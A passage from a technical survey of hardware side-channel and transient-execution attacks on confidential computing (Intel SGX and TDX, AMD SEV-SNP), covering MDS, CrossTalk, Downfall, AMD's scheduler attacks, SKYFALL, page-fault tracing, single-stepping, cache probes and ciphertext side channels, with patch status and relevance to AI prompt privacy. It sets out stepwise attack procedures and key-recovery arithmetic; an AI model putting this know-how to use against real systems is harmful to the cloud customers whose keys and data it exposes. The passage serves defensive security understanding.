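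The worst result for confidential computing was the theft of keys from Intel's own enclaves. SGX relies on a few enclaves that Intel supplies, one of which signs attestation reports for all the others on the machine. Van Bulck and colleagues extracted full keys from these enclaves, which would let an attacker launch rogue enclaves and forge attestation responses. SgxPectre also obtained attestation keys in 2018, but it needed suitable gadgets in the enclave's software.

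To pass as an enclave, the thief's ordinary program creates a key pair, writes a report containing the software hash that the client expects and the new public key, and signs it with the stolen attestation key. The client then encrypts its prompt with a key that the thief controls. To protect privacy, SGX's signature scheme at the time also hid which chip had signed a report, so a client could not identify and avoid the compromised machine.

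In a passage quoted by Anjuna, which sells SGX tools, the researchers stressed that they had exploited a "microarchitectural implementation bug" and had not undermined SGX's design. That is a fair defence of the design, but until Intel issued new keys that only patched machines could obtain, a valid signature no longer proved that an enclave existed.

### Sampling data in transit

Meltdown and Foreshadow let the attacker choose which address to read. In May 2019, several teams published microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks, which instead read whatever data is passing through the small buffers between a core's registers and its caches.

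When a load misses the L1 cache, the core reserves a fill buffer to collect the 64-byte line as it arrives and carries on with other work. The store buffer holds the address and data of each recent write until the L1 cache can take it. Load ports carry data into the registers. Old bytes can stay in all three structures until new ones overwrite them, which is harmless as long as every load waits for its own data.

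A processor may return data for a load before it has dealt with a problem that stops the load from completing normally. The load may refer to a page that the program cannot access, or it may need a microcode assist, an internal routine for rare cases such as updating a page table's record of which pages a program has used. In either case, the core will cancel or repeat the load, so the first result does not affect the program's correctness. Vulnerable processors returned whatever an internal buffer still contained, and later instructions computed with that data until the core cancelled them. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) identified microcode assists as a cause of transient execution that earlier work had overlooked.

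An attack on the fill buffers works like this:

1. The victim loads a secret, which passes through a fill buffer.
2. The attacker runs a load that will fault or need an assist. It does so on the same core, either on the other SMT thread or just after the victim has run.
3. The core transiently supplies a stale byte. The attacker can choose the byte's position within the 64-byte line but not which line it comes from.
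4. The attacker's next instruction uses the byte to touch one of 256 cache lines, and Flush+Reload recovers it.
5. The attacker repeats this thousands of times.

Most of the samples are useless. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) cites a comparison of the sampling to drinking from a firehose. The attacker therefore needs the victim to handle the secret repeatedly. In a scenario from the discoverers of RIDL, a 2019 attack, the victim's VM runs a login server, and the attacker keeps connecting to it so that login data keeps passing through the buffers.

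The attacker can then filter the samples by what it already knows. Suppose the secret is a password entry that begins with "root:". The attacker samples several neighbouring bytes at a time and keeps only the samples that start with those five characters. If 50 samples remain and 41 of them continue with a dollar sign, the next character is probably a dollar sign. The attacker then searches for "oot:$" to find the character after that. (The counts are illustrative.)

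A random key has no known beginning, so an attacker can instead join overlapping samples and test each candidate key on data encrypted with it. Sometimes part of a key is enough. Moghimi, in *Revisiting Isolated and Trusted Execution via Microarchitectural Cryptanalysis*, sampled fragments of the secrets in OpenSSL's RSA code and calculated the full keys with lattice methods, which reconstruct numbers from partial information. The RSA code was constant-time, meaning its speed did not depend on the key, but this did not prevent the attack because MDS captures the data itself. Data-oblivious code also fails to stop this kind of attack, although it protects against an observer of memory accesses.

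RIDL and ZombieLoad both read fill buffers, and both worked against SGX. According to the SGX survey, RIDL obtained only data that was not already in the L1 cache, while ZombieLoad worked whether or not the data was there. *ZombieLoad* (2019) reports recovering AES keys and SGX sealing keys. Fallout read the store buffer, which let an ordinary program reconstruct what the kernel had just written. Fallout did not work against SGX because the processor flushes the store buffer at the enclave's boundary.

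Intel's microcode update made an existing instruction, VERW, also overwrite these buffers. Operating systems run it before they switch a core to less trusted code. Intel also has the processor clear the buffers whenever a program enters or leaves an SGX enclave. Neither measure helps while the attacker and victim run at the same time on two SMT threads of the same core, and *ZombieLoad* concludes that disabling SMT was the only workaround for the processors of the time.

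Clearing the buffers also failed to stop some attacks on a single thread. *CacheOut* (2020) describes an undocumented path through which data evicted from the L1 cache sometimes enters a fill buffer. After the operating system cleared the buffers, an attacker could evict the victim's data from the L1 cache and sample it from the fill buffer. The attacker also regained some control over what it sampled by choosing which part of the cache to evict.

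### CrossTalk reaches another core

CrossTalk, which VUSec disclosed in June 2020, let attackers read data from other cores on some chips. Keeping cloud customers on separate cores stops attacks that work only within one core, but it did not stop this one. Certain instructions need a result from outside the core, such as a random number from the chip's shared generator. The result passes through a staging buffer shared by all the cores, then through the requesting core's fill buffers. An attacker on another core could make a similar request, which pulled the victim's leftover number from the staging buffer into the attacker's fill buffers, and sample it there.

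VUSec used this to steal a private key from an SGX enclave on a different core after the enclave had made a single signature. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, with

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *h* is derived from the hash of the message, *d* is the private key, *n* is a public constant and *k* is a random number that the signer must keep secret. Whoever learns *k* can calculate

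*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*.

The enclave took *k* from the shared generator. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a table of its processors and the flaws that affect them, shows that Skylake Xeon E3 chips, made for small servers, needed new microcode and software. The larger Skylake Xeon Scalable chips were not affected.

### Downfall and the vector registers

Processors use vector registers, which hold several numbers at once, for arithmetic, encryption and copying memory. Moghimi's *Downfall* (2023) showed that these registers also leak. The gather instruction collects values scattered across memory into one vector register. When it ran transiently, it could pass on data that another program had left in the core's internal vector registers. According to TechTarget's *Google unveils 'Downfall' attacks, vulnerability in Intel chips*, Moghimi considers the root cause to be memory inside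 the core that applications share and that is hard to isolate, and regards gather as merely the tool.

Moghimi (2023) demonstrated the theft of 128-bit and 256-bit AES keys from another user. Thinkst's abstract for the talk *Single Instruction Multiple Data Leaks in Cutting-edge CPUs, AKA Downfall* also reports the theft of an SGX enclave's sealing key. It describes how an attacker can obtain even data that the victim program had not requested. A common instruction for copying memory prefetches bytes past the end of what it copies, and Moghimi used this to read data from the Linux kernel. On a vulnerable processor, an AI server would be exposed whenever it used vector registers to decrypt a prompt or copy its text.

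### Load Value Injection feeds data to the victim

Load Value Injection (LVI), which Van Bulck, Moghimi and others published in 2020, reverses the direction of data sampling. The attacker fills a buffer with a value of its choice. When a load in the victim then faults or needs an assist, the victim transiently receives the attacker's value instead of its own data. If the victim uses that value as an address, it reads from a location the attacker chose, and its next instructions may leave a trace of a secret in the cache. LVI therefore needs suitable code in the victim, as Spectre does.

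The attacker also has to make the victim's loads fail at the right moment. A malicious host can do this to an SGX enclave through the page tables, but an ordinary program has little power to do it to another program. Intel states in its table that it knows of no real-world impact outside SGX, and it released mitigations only for SGX software. Developers rebuild their enclaves with tools that add barriers, which make a vulnerable load finish before the next instructions can use its result.

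Downfall also has an injection variant. In August 2026, Intel disclosed a form of LVI in which the injected value is zero. It affects third-generation Xeons and some older client chips, requires a privileged attacker, and has a microcode fix.

### ÆPIC Leak needs no transient execution

ÆPIC Leak (2022) exploited an ordinary hardware bug. Each core has an interrupt controller, the APIC, whose registers software can read through a range of memory addresses. Some addresses in that range have no register behind them. On affected chips, reading those addresses returned stale data from a queue between the L2 cache and the last-level cache. The data came back as the load's normal result, so the attacker did not need to time anything or race an exception.

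Only privileged software can read the APIC's registers directly, and on an ordinary server such software can already read everything. The bug therefore mattered for SGX, and the researchers used it to recover SGX keys. It also shows that a processor without transient execution could still leak data from its internal buffers.

### Which Intel servers are still affected?

TDX runs on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6. Intel's table gives the following fixes for them and for two earlier generations:

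| Flaw | Skylake Xeon Scalable | Third-generation Xeon (Ice Lake) | Xeons with TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Software | Not affected | Not affected |
| Foreshadow | Microcode and software | Not affected | Not affected |
| RIDL, ZombieLoad, Fallout | Microcode and software | Not affected | Not affected |
| CrossTalk | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| LVI (2020) | None planned | Not affected | Not affected |
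| LVI with zeros (2026) | Not affected | Microcode | Not affected |
| Downfall | Microcode | Microcode | Not affected |
| ÆPIC Leak | Not affected | Microcode and software | Hardware and software on the 4th and 5th generations; Xeon 6 not affected |

Intel sometimes also uses "not affected" to mean that it fixed the flaw in hardware. An up-to-date TDX server should therefore be protected against all of the older flaws. Of the flaws in the table, only ÆPIC Leak still requires software on these servers in addition to the hardware fix.

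That answer calls for caution because Ice Lake chips were immune to the MDS attacks of 2019, yet Downfall and ÆPIC Leak extracted data from other parts of them. The SGX demonstrations are only indirect evidence about TDX, which arrived on processors that already had most of the fixes. Intel is now retiring SGX, and LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reports that Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include it.

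In February 2026, Intel fixed six flaws in the TDX Module, five of which Google's researchers had reported. One of the five, CVE-2025-27572, could expose sensitive information to a malicious hypervisor during transient execution. Intel rated the attack as highly complex, but the flaw affected older versions of the module on every processor generation that runs TDX. A firmware update fixes the flaw.

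In August, Intel disclosed another data leak on Xeon 6 processors with TDX, which it attributed to insufficiently fine-grained access controls rather than transient execution. Intel has released a microcode update and plans to renew the platform's attestation so that clients can tell patched machines from unpatched ones.

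## What have the AMD scheduler attacks leaked from confidential virtual machines?

AMD's processors escaped most of the Meltdown-class attacks that worked on Intel's, but they leak stale data in another way. AMD calls these leaks Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). It disclosed the first two in July 2025 and acknowledged that a malicious hypervisor might use them to infer a confidential VM's data. In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published *SKYFALL*, which used such leaks to recover saved register values and a disk-encryption key from VMs protected by SEV-SNP. To get the key, the researchers first altered the guest's kernel.

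### Instructions that start on the wrong data

An instruction that needs a value from memory must wait for the load that fetches it. A load that hits the L1 cache takes a predictable few cycles, so the core's scheduler can start the waiting instruction just in time to receive the value, before the core has confirmed that the load succeeded. This saves a little time on almost every load.

Sometimes the load has not succeeded, which AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) calls a false completion. By the time the core detects it, the next instructions may already have run on invalid data, which can be left over from another program. The core then repeats the load and reruns the instructions that depend on it with the right value, so the program's results are correct, as they are after any other transient execution.

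Flush+Reload cannot recover the invalid data, because loads and stores that depend on it do not fetch anything or change the cache. The invalid value can still affect how long other instructions take, which an attacker can measure. AMD does not specify which instructions, but division is a possible example, because on many processors it takes longer for some numbers than for others. A division that uses the invalid value could delay other work by an amount that depends on the value.

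Such effects are small, so the attacker has to average many measurements. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker's code runs 2 cycles slower when a secret bit is 1, and that unrelated activity gives single measurements a standard deviation of 40 cycles. The average of *n* measurements has a standard error of 40/√*n* cycles. After 6,400 measurements, the standard error is half a cycle, and the 2-cycle delay is easy to detect.

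AMD considers TSA hard to exploit mainly because the attacker typically has to invoke the victim repeatedly. The core updates the structures involved after each false completion, so the conditions for the attack have to be recreated. This is easiest when the attacker and victim already communicate, as a program does with the kernel. The attacker must also be able to run its own code on the machine, and AMD does not believe that a malicious website could carry out the attack.

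### TSA-SQ, TSA-L1 and TSA-Fill

The variants differ in where the invalid data comes from. In TSA-SQ, it comes from the store queue, which holds writes the core has not finished. If store-to-load forwarding matches a load to a write whose data is not ready, the load may receive whatever an earlier write left in the same queue entry. AMD found that this could leak kernel data to an ordinary program. It considers a leak between a hypervisor and a VM unlikely, because the queue is small and switching between them makes enough new writes to overwrite the old data.

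TSA-L1 leaks data from the L1 data cache, which makes it more dangerous. The flaw lies in a shortcut for finding a line in that cache. On AMD's Zen 4 cores, the L1 data cache has 64 sets, each with eight places for a line, called ways. Each line holds 64 bytes, so one line from every set covers 4,096 bytes, the size of a page. Address translation changes which page an address refers to but not the position within the page, so the core can select the set immediately. To find out which way holds the line, it needs the physical address, and the translation takes time.

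The core predicts the way instead of waiting. It computes a micro-tag, a short hash of the virtual address, and compares it with the micro-tags recorded for the lines in that set. If one matches, the core starts reading from that line's way and checks the full physical address afterwards. Different addresses can share a micro-tag because a short hash has far fewer possible values than an address.

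For example, suppose a victim's secret is in set 9, way 5, with micro-tag 90. An attacker running next on the same core picks one of its own pages whose addresses also hash to 90, and loads the byte at offset 576 (9 × 64), which maps to set 9. The attacker's data is not in the cache, but the micro-tag matches way 5, so the load falsely completes with the victim's data and the attacker's next instructions begin using it. The full address check then fails, and the core repeats the load.

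According to AMD, an attacker could use TSA-L1 to infer anything in the L1 data cache. The data could leak from the kernel to a program, from the hypervisor to a guest, or from one guest to another. TSA-L1 does not work between two SMT threads because they do not share micro-tags, so the attacker has to run on the victim's core after the victim does. A malicious host can arrange this, but a co-tenant has to rely on chance.

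AMD published the third variant, CVE-2026-0004, in November 2026. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it may also let an attacker infer data in the L1 data cache. The Xen Project, which maintains an open-source hypervisor, calls this variant TSA-Fill.

Systematic testing uncovered the first two. According to The Hacker News' *AMD Warns of New Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), AMD credited a study by researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich. That study, *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), tests whether one security domain, such as a VM or the kernel, can observe another when it should not. Microsoft's *Revizor*, which lists TSA-L1 among its finds, runs randomly generated programs on real processors and looks for differences in cache or timing behaviour that should not exist. Earlier researchers mostly had to guess which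 buffer might leak and then build an attack on it. Random testing does not require that guess, but it can only find leaks that its programs happen to trigger.

### AMD's correction on Zen 5

In July 2025, AMD stated that TSA affected only Family 19h, its designation for Zen 3 and Zen 4, which include the third- and fourth-generation EPYC server chips (Milan and Genoa). AMD's guidance listed most of the newer Zen 5 processors as not vulnerable. AMD reversed this in November 2026. Zen 5 has both older flaws and the new one, though AMD says the chips are "impacted differently from previously characterized AMD processors".

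For about 16 months, anyone who followed AMD's guidance had reason to leave the TSA protections off on its newest servers. The correction is awkward for AMD, which had analysed these particular flaws and reached the wrong conclusion.

Google Cloud uses the fifth-generation EPYC chips, code-named Turin, in five affected machine series: C4D, N4D, H4D, Z4D and G4. The G4 machines are GPU hosts with NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards. TSA reads the CPU's caches and queues, so it could expose a prompt during tokenization but not model weights or a KV cache in the GPU's memory.

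Google has already added protections between VMs, and between VMs and the host. The remaining risk is inside a VM, where one program could infer data belonging to another program or to the guest's kernel. On a G4 machine, that could matter if an AI agent runs untrusted code in the same VM as the model server.

To close this gap, the customer must install a patched operating system and then stop and restart the VM, after Google has updated the processor information that the VM receives. Without the new information, the guest's kernel does not turn on its protections. Google warns that rebooting the guest operating system is not enough. The Hacker News found on 12 November that Google did not explain how customers could tell when the update had reached their VM. Google rates the flaws as medium severity, and neither company has reported any exploitation.

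### SKYFALL and the VM that fails to start

AMD's 2025 microcode was supposed to protect SEV-SNP guests from TSA attacks by the hypervisor, with no action needed from the guests. *SKYFALL* bypassed this protection by combining a gap in it with a discovery about micro-tags.

Earlier TSA attacks used only micro-tags computed from virtual addresses, the addresses that ordinary software uses. *SKYFALL* showed that the core also computes micro-tags for physical addresses and for addresses in its own internal memory. Some privileged instructions access memory by physical address, and the lines they bring into the L1 cache also get micro-tags. A virtual address can have the same micro-tag as one of these lines even though it refers to different memory, so an attacker can sample data to which they have no virtual address.

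The gap in the protection concerns how a VM starts. Whenever a confidential VM stops running, the processor saves the contents of its registers in an encrypted area of memory, and it loads them again when the VM resumes. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes what happens if the hypervisor deliberately makes the VM fail to start. Together with the collisions, this gives the following attack:

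1. The host tells the processor to run the confidential VM but arranges for the start to fail.
2. Before the failure, the processor reads part of the VM's saved state. A decrypted copy enters the L1 cache, with a micro-tag computed from its physical address.
3. The start fails, and the processor returns control to the host without the usual cleanup.
4. The host loads from a virtual address of its own that maps to the same cache set and has the same micro-tag. The load falsely completes with the guest's data.
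5. The host infers the data from its effect on the timing of other instructions, repeating the attempt as often as necessary.

The need to repeat the attack, which AMD considered an obstacle, should be much less of an obstacle here. The VM never runs between attempts, so its saved registers should stay the same, and each failed start can put them in the cache again.

### What SKYFALL recovered

The researchers used this technique to read a VM's saved register values. Registers hold the data a program is processing, which in an AI service may include a few characters of a prompt or part of a session key. The demonstrations did not target an AI service, but the attack does not depend on what kind of software the VM runs.

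The attacks also recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM. A malicious host usually stores the encrypted disk already, so the key would let it read the disk's contents. If the disk holds a proprietary model, the host could get all of the weights by leaking a few dozen bytes, without sampling the weights themselves.

The key is only in the registers for brief moments, however. For the demonstration, the researchers changed the guest's kernel so that it paused at the right one. A real host could not normally do this unnoticed, because the VM's attestation reports would reveal the altered kernel. (*Mior*, an attack published in the same week, *Mior* (2026) explains, can forge these reports, but it does so by corrupting SEV-SNP's memory protections during start-up rather than through a side channel.)

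The researchers argue that a real attacker would not need the altered kernel and could instead single-step the unmodified VM, interrupting it after each instruction until the key reached the registers. *SEV-Step* (2023) had already shown that a host can reliably single-step SEV-SNP VMs. A real attack would still need to recognise the right moment among a great many instructions, a step that the key-leak demonstration did not include.

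*SKYFALL* can read a VM's memory as well as its registers, but The Hacker News reports that this works only within narrow limits. It is therefore much weaker than Foreshadow was against SGX. Prompts in memory are harder to reach than values that pass through the saved registers.

The researchers also used the physical-address collisions to recover microcode patches after the processor had decrypted them. In another demonstration, they read protected data belonging to System Management Mode, a processor mode in which firmware runs out of reach of the operating system and hypervisor. Neither the patches nor this data contains customers' prompts, but a decrypted patch could help an attacker work out what AMD had changed and look for the corresponding weakness on unpatched machines.

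All of these attacks require control of the hypervisor or similarly privileged software. A co-tenant with an ordinary VM cannot make another customer's VM fail to start, so the attack on guest state matters only to customers who rely on SEV-SNP to protect their VMs from the host.

### Patches and how a client can check them

AMD mitigates TSA with new microcode that makes the VERW instruction also clear the structures behind the leak. Intel had already adapted VERW to clear its own leaky buffers. AMD recommends that operating systems and hypervisors run VERW whenever the core switches from trusted to untrusted code, and before a thread goes idle, because the thread's old writes may then become visible to the other thread on the core. Flushing the cache may not stop TSA-L1, so VERW is the only mitigation AMD recommends. AMD warns that it may reduce performance but gives no figure.

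| Flaw | Source of the leaked data | Processors | State of the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA-SQ (CVE-2024-36350) | Earlier writes in the store queue | Zen 3, Zen 4, Zen 5 | Zen 3 and 4: microcode from July 2025. Zen 5: microcode in Linux's firmware collection since 23 September 2026 |
| TSA-L1 (CVE-2024-36357) | L1 line with a matching micro-tag | Zen 3, Zen 4, Zen 5 | As for TSA-SQ |
| TSA-Fill (CVE-2026-0004) | L1 data cache | Zen 5 | Microcode as for the other flaws on Zen 5; Linux and Xen patches available by 12 November 2026 |
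| SKYFALL (CVE-2026-40671) | L1 lines loaded by physical or internal address | EPYC with SEV-SNP | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The *SKYFALL* microcode was ready three months before the attack became public. The platform firmware goes to server makers first, and customers must then get a BIOS update from them, so some machines will receive it later than AMD's date suggests. Patches for the Zen 5 flaws have also reached users unevenly. On 12 November, Debian had fixed TSA-Fill only in its unstable branch, and its security tracker still listed the kernels in its other current branches as vulnerable.

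An ordinary guest relies on the hypervisor to report whether its processor has the TSA flaws and whether VERW clears them, but a confidential VM cannot trust that report. A malicious host could claim that the processor is immune so that the guest never runs VERW, though AMD's SEV-SNP firmware blocks this claim on the platforms AMD recognises as affected. A host that has not loaded the necessary microcode could also claim that VERW works, so AMD tells guest owners to check the microcode version in the attestation report. A client can use the same check to refuse servers without the August microcode for *SKYFALL*.

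## What can a cloud host observe without reading any protected memory?

Chip makers can fix the processor flaws that transient-execution attacks depend on, but a host can still learn a good deal about a confidential VM on a fully patched machine. The host supplies the VM's memory, decides when the VM runs and handles the interrupts that stop it, and these tasks all give it information about what the VM is doing. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AMD, Intel and Arm all exclude leaks through page tables and caches from their guarantees, which leaves application developers to prevent them.

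### Why the host sees more than a co-tenant

Unlike a co-tenant, the host can pause the victim while it examines the caches and counters. It can also reduce measurement noise by fixing the clock speed and disabling the prefetchers. Attestation shows the customer only a few of the machine's settings, such as whether SMT is available.

The operator can also prepare an attack by running a service's published software on a test machine. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who does this with known inputs, records the signals and trains a classifier on them.

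In services with an independent relay, such as WhatsApp's, an attacker who has compromised a single server can't ensure that a particular user's request reaches that server unless the relay cooperates.

### Page faults

When a VM uses a page that the second page table marks as absent, the processor stops the VM and gives the hypervisor the page's address. Hypervisors need these page faults to hand out memory on demand, but a malicious host can cause them deliberately:

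1. The host marks all the VM's pages absent and lets the VM run.
2. The VM touches a page and stops. The host records the address and makes that page available.
3. The VM continues until it needs another page. The host records that one, makes it available and marks the previous page absent again.

The host obtains an ordered list of the pages the VM used. If a program approves loans with code on page 12 and refuses them with code on page 40, the list reveals its decision. Researchers call this a controlled channel. It has almost none of the noise of cache timing, and encryption does not hide it because the host needs only the addresses. In 2015, Xu and colleagues used page faults to extract full text documents and images from SGX enclaves (described in Berthilsson and Gehrmann, *Lost in the Pages*, 2025).

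An SEV-SNP host can mark pages absent directly. TDX makes this harder because only the TDX Module can edit the second page table. But the module lets the host block and unblock ranges of private memory, which the host needs for tasks such as moving a VM to another machine. If the VM touches a blocked page, the module reports the address to the host. Hornetz and colleagues used this to build a tracing method called SEPTrace. It can start with 2-megabyte ranges, then split the interesting one into 4-kilobyte pages. A forum post, *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, proposes removing or restricting the block and unblock calls.

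### Single-stepping

A page holds many instructions, so page faults alone may not reveal a short branch. The host can see more by setting the core's timer to interrupt the VM just after it resumes. Interrupts take effect between instructions, so with the right delay the VM completes exactly one. If the timer fires too early, no instruction completes and the host tries again.

SGX-Step, which Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2017, made single-stepping reliable against enclaves. Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues did the same for AMD's confidential VMs in *SEV-Step* (2023) and combined it with a cache attack to recover a disk-encryption key from a single run. They also showed that the time a step takes can reveal the type of instruction and something about the numbers it processed.

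The simplest use of single-stepping is to count instructions. Suppose a program executes six instructions on a page if a secret bit is 0 and nine if it is 1. The page faults are identical in both cases, but the host can learn the bit from the instruction count. Berthilsson and Gehrmann combined page faults with single-stepping on SEV-SNP to identify the instructions of a secret WebAssembly program running in an interpreter inside the VM. They recovered more than 70% of the code in most cases, compared with at most about 50% in an earlier attack on SGX.

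But single-stepping is slow. Zhang and colleagues measured one test program at 0.46 milliseconds without monitoring, 0.56 seconds with page-fault tracing, and 8.67 seconds with both page-fault tracing and single-stepping. They left single-stepping out of their evaluation partly for this reason.

TDX has a dedicated defence against single-stepping, which Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth analysed in *TDXdown* (2024). An interrupt returns control to the TDX Module before the host. The module checks whether the VM has advanced through its code by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction, or whether at least 4,096 ticks of the clock counter have passed. If neither is true, the module treats the interrupt as possible single-stepping and executes a random number of further instructions, between 1 and 32, before it informs the host.

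Both parts of this defence failed. The counter ticks at a fixed rate, so the host could slow the core down until a single instruction appeared to take a normal amount of time. The module created the random delay by running the VM one instruction at a time, and each step left traces in the cache that the host could count. Wilke and colleagues called this second attack StumbleStepping and used it to steal a signing key from the wolfSSL library.

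In its announcement *TDXDown* (2024), Intel describes the defence as defence in depth and says the attacks may make it easier to exploit weaknesses already present in cryptographic software. Intel fixed the timing check but left developers to deal with instruction counting. The new check counts the instructions the VM has executed. In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher and colleagues got around this check too, by using their own confidential VMs to predict the module's random numbers. Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour, and a service that enforces time limits would probably detect the delay. Intel has announced plans to fix this as well.

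### Cache state on AMD and Intel

Tracing cache lines is 64 times finer than tracing pages. On AMD servers, Zhang and colleagues used Prime+Probe between page faults on all 64 cache sets that a page's lines can occupy. When the VM displaces one of the host's lines from the L2 cache, that line normally moves to the L3 cache, where a read takes only about 40 cycles longer. The researchers used a processor setting to keep their lines out of the L3 cache, so displaced lines went to main memory and the difference grew to more than 700 cycles.

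TDX allows a more precise test. The host can read a line of the VM's memory using a different encryption key, but it gets back only a fixed pattern. The cache does not keep copies of the same physical line under two keys, so it must remove the VM's copy before loading the host's. This slows the read, especially if the VM has changed the line, because the processor must then write the new data back to memory. Hornetz and colleagues call this technique Load+Probe. A slow read means that the VM used the line, whereas in Flush+Reload a fast read does.

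TSX-Probe detects the same conflict without a timer. Intel's TSX feature lets a program group memory accesses into a transaction, which the processor cancels if something interferes. When the host reads the line inside a transaction, the processor cancels the transaction if the VM's copy is in that core's L1 cache. The probing program doesn't need kernel privileges once the host has given it access to the address.

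MWAIT-Probe uses an instruction that puts a core to sleep until another core accesses a chosen cache line. The processor monitors the line's physical address, so the host's core wakes when the VM accesses that line. Google (2023) had raised the possibility of both this attack and the page-blocking attack in a security review, before TDX hardware was available for testing.

| TDX signal | Smallest unit | Works from another core | Why encryption does not hide it |
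|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | 4-kilobyte page | Yes | The host receives the address of the blocked page |
| Load+Probe | 64-byte line | Yes | The host's read displaces the VM's copy, whatever the key |
| TSX-Probe | 64-byte line | No | The same conflict cancels the transaction |
| MWAIT-Probe | 64-byte line | Yes | The processor watches the address, not the contents |

Of the four, only Load+Probe distinguishes reads from writes. The host can also use SEPTrace and MWAIT-Probe to detect when the VM reaches a particular point in its program, so that the host can start another measurement at the right moment.

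The TDXRay tool combines page blocking with a cache probe. It waits for the VM to reach a target page, then unblocks that page and blocks another that the VM will need soon. When the VM stops at the second page, the host tests which of the target page's 64 lines are in the cache. This works on unmodified VMs, and Hornetz and colleagues later used it to recover prompts from a tokenizer.

### The AES benchmark

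To compare the cache probes, the researchers attacked an old AES implementation that uses lookup tables. OpenSSL disables this implementation by default because it leaks, but it is a standard test for cache attacks.

In the first round of encryption, the program looks up entry *p* ⊕ *k* in a table of 256 entries, where *p* is a byte of the plaintext, *k* is a byte of the key and ⊕ combines their bits by exclusive or. Each entry takes four bytes, so a cache line holds 16 of them. The lookup therefore uses line

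⌊(*p* ⊕ *k*) / 16⌋.

An attacker who chooses *p* and sees the line can work out the upper four bits of *k*. For example, if *p* is 48 and the lookup uses line 10, *k* must be between 144 and 159. Later rounds use the same table and access many of its other lines, so the attacker repeats the encryption to find the line that appears most consistently.

| Method | Encryptions per plaintext byte | Success rate | Average time |
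|---|---|---|---|
| TSX-Probe | 100 | 100% | 89 ms |
| Load+Probe with a performance counter | 100 | 100% | 170 ms |
| Load+Probe with a timer | 2,000 | 99.4% | 1.84 s |
| MWAIT-Probe | 5,000 | 97.7% | 239 ms |

Hornetz and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on a Xeon 6 processor. "Success" meant recovering only part of the first key byte, and the attack assumed that the host already knew where the table was. The benchmark therefore measures how clean the signals are, not how quickly a host could steal a key. *TDXploit* recovered a full key from this kind of AES code with 8,986 recorded encryptions, using a related technique called Flush+Flush, which measures how long the processor takes to remove a line from the cache.

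### Performance counters

Processors count events such as executed instructions and mispredicted branches to help engineers find bottlenecks. SGX stops these counters while an enclave runs, but SEV-SNP originally left them running for confidential VMs. *CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner et al., 2025) tested 335 event types and found that the host could observe 228 of them.

AMD had argued that counters could identify which program was running but that customers needed to protect their data, not their code. Gast and colleagues showed that counters can also reveal data when that data determines which instructions run. They single-stepped a VM and read the counters after each instruction. If the count of taken branches rose by one, the program had taken the branch, which revealed the key bit if one controlled that branch. They recovered RSA-4096 private keys from Mbed TLS, each from a single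 signature and in under eight minutes.

Some counters let the host guess a six-digit login code in 31 tries on average, instead of about 500,000. Others revealed the length of division results, which gives some information about the numbers involved.

In response, AMD planned to virtualise the counters on Zen 5 so that the host could no longer read the guest's events. Zhang and colleagues noted that KVM, Linux's hypervisor, did not yet support this. On TDX, the host can use its own counters to detect the side effects of its cache probes, as in the counter-based version of Load+Probe.

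### Memory-bandwidth monitors

AMD servers also measure how much data each customer's work moves between the L3 cache and main memory, so that operators can keep one VM from slowing the others. Neela, Fiedler and colleagues found that this monitor is accurate to a single 64-byte line (*A Systematic Look at Quality-of-Service Feature Effects*). The host can read it without interrupting the VM or even running code on the same core, so the VM has nothing to detect.

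In one test, a person typed into a text editor inside a confidential VM through a remote desktop. Each keystroke caused a burst of memory traffic. By sampling this traffic 100 times a second, the host detected keystrokes with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false detections) of 89%. The score rose to 96% when the host restricted the VM to a small part of the L3 cache, which forced more data through main memory. The times between keystrokes can help an attacker guess the text.

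In a second test, the attacker tried to recognise which of 20 popular websites a browser in the VM was opening, among visits to many other sites. The F1 score was 45% without restrictions and 72% with the strictest limit on memory bandwidth. That limit made the browser about ten times slower, however, which a user would notice.

A chatbot normally sends the user's text as a single message when the user presses send, so the keystroke attack would not work on most AI services. A remote desktop hosted in a confidential VM is a better target. Neela and colleagues reported their results to AMD in August 2025, which considered them out of scope. The researchers see no way to virtualise these monitors as AMD did with the performance counters, but suggest making the monitors less precise.

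### Repeated ciphertext

SEV-SNP prevents the host from decrypting a VM's memory but has traditionally let it read the ciphertext. The memory controller encrypts each 16-byte block separately. With *P* as the plaintext and *T* as a value that depends on the block's address, the ciphertext is

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *E* is AES encryption with the VM's key. Neither the key nor *T* changes while the VM exists, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The host cannot read a variable, but it can tell when the variable returns to an earlier value.

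Observing changes in ciphertext can defeat data-oblivious code, which often hides a decision by writing to memory whether or not the value changes. An observer of the cache sees the same write each time, but the ciphertext changes only if the value does.

An attacker who only watches ciphertext is limited to values that repeat. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) removes that limit by having the host ask AMD's security processor to move a page of the VM's memory to another physical address, which re-encrypts the page with that address's *T*. The attacker first gets the VM to store a guess, for instance by sending it data over the network, and records the guess's ciphertext at a chosen address. The attacker then moves the secret to the same address. If the two ciphertexts match, the guess was right.

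A random 16-byte block would still need about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. Schlüter and colleagues therefore looked for programs that change a block one byte at a time. A common instruction for copying memory does this if the host interrupts it after each byte. An attacker who already knows the other 15 bytes has at most 256 values to test for each new byte, or 4,096 for the whole block. They recovered passwords, cryptographic keys and a web server's session cookies this way.

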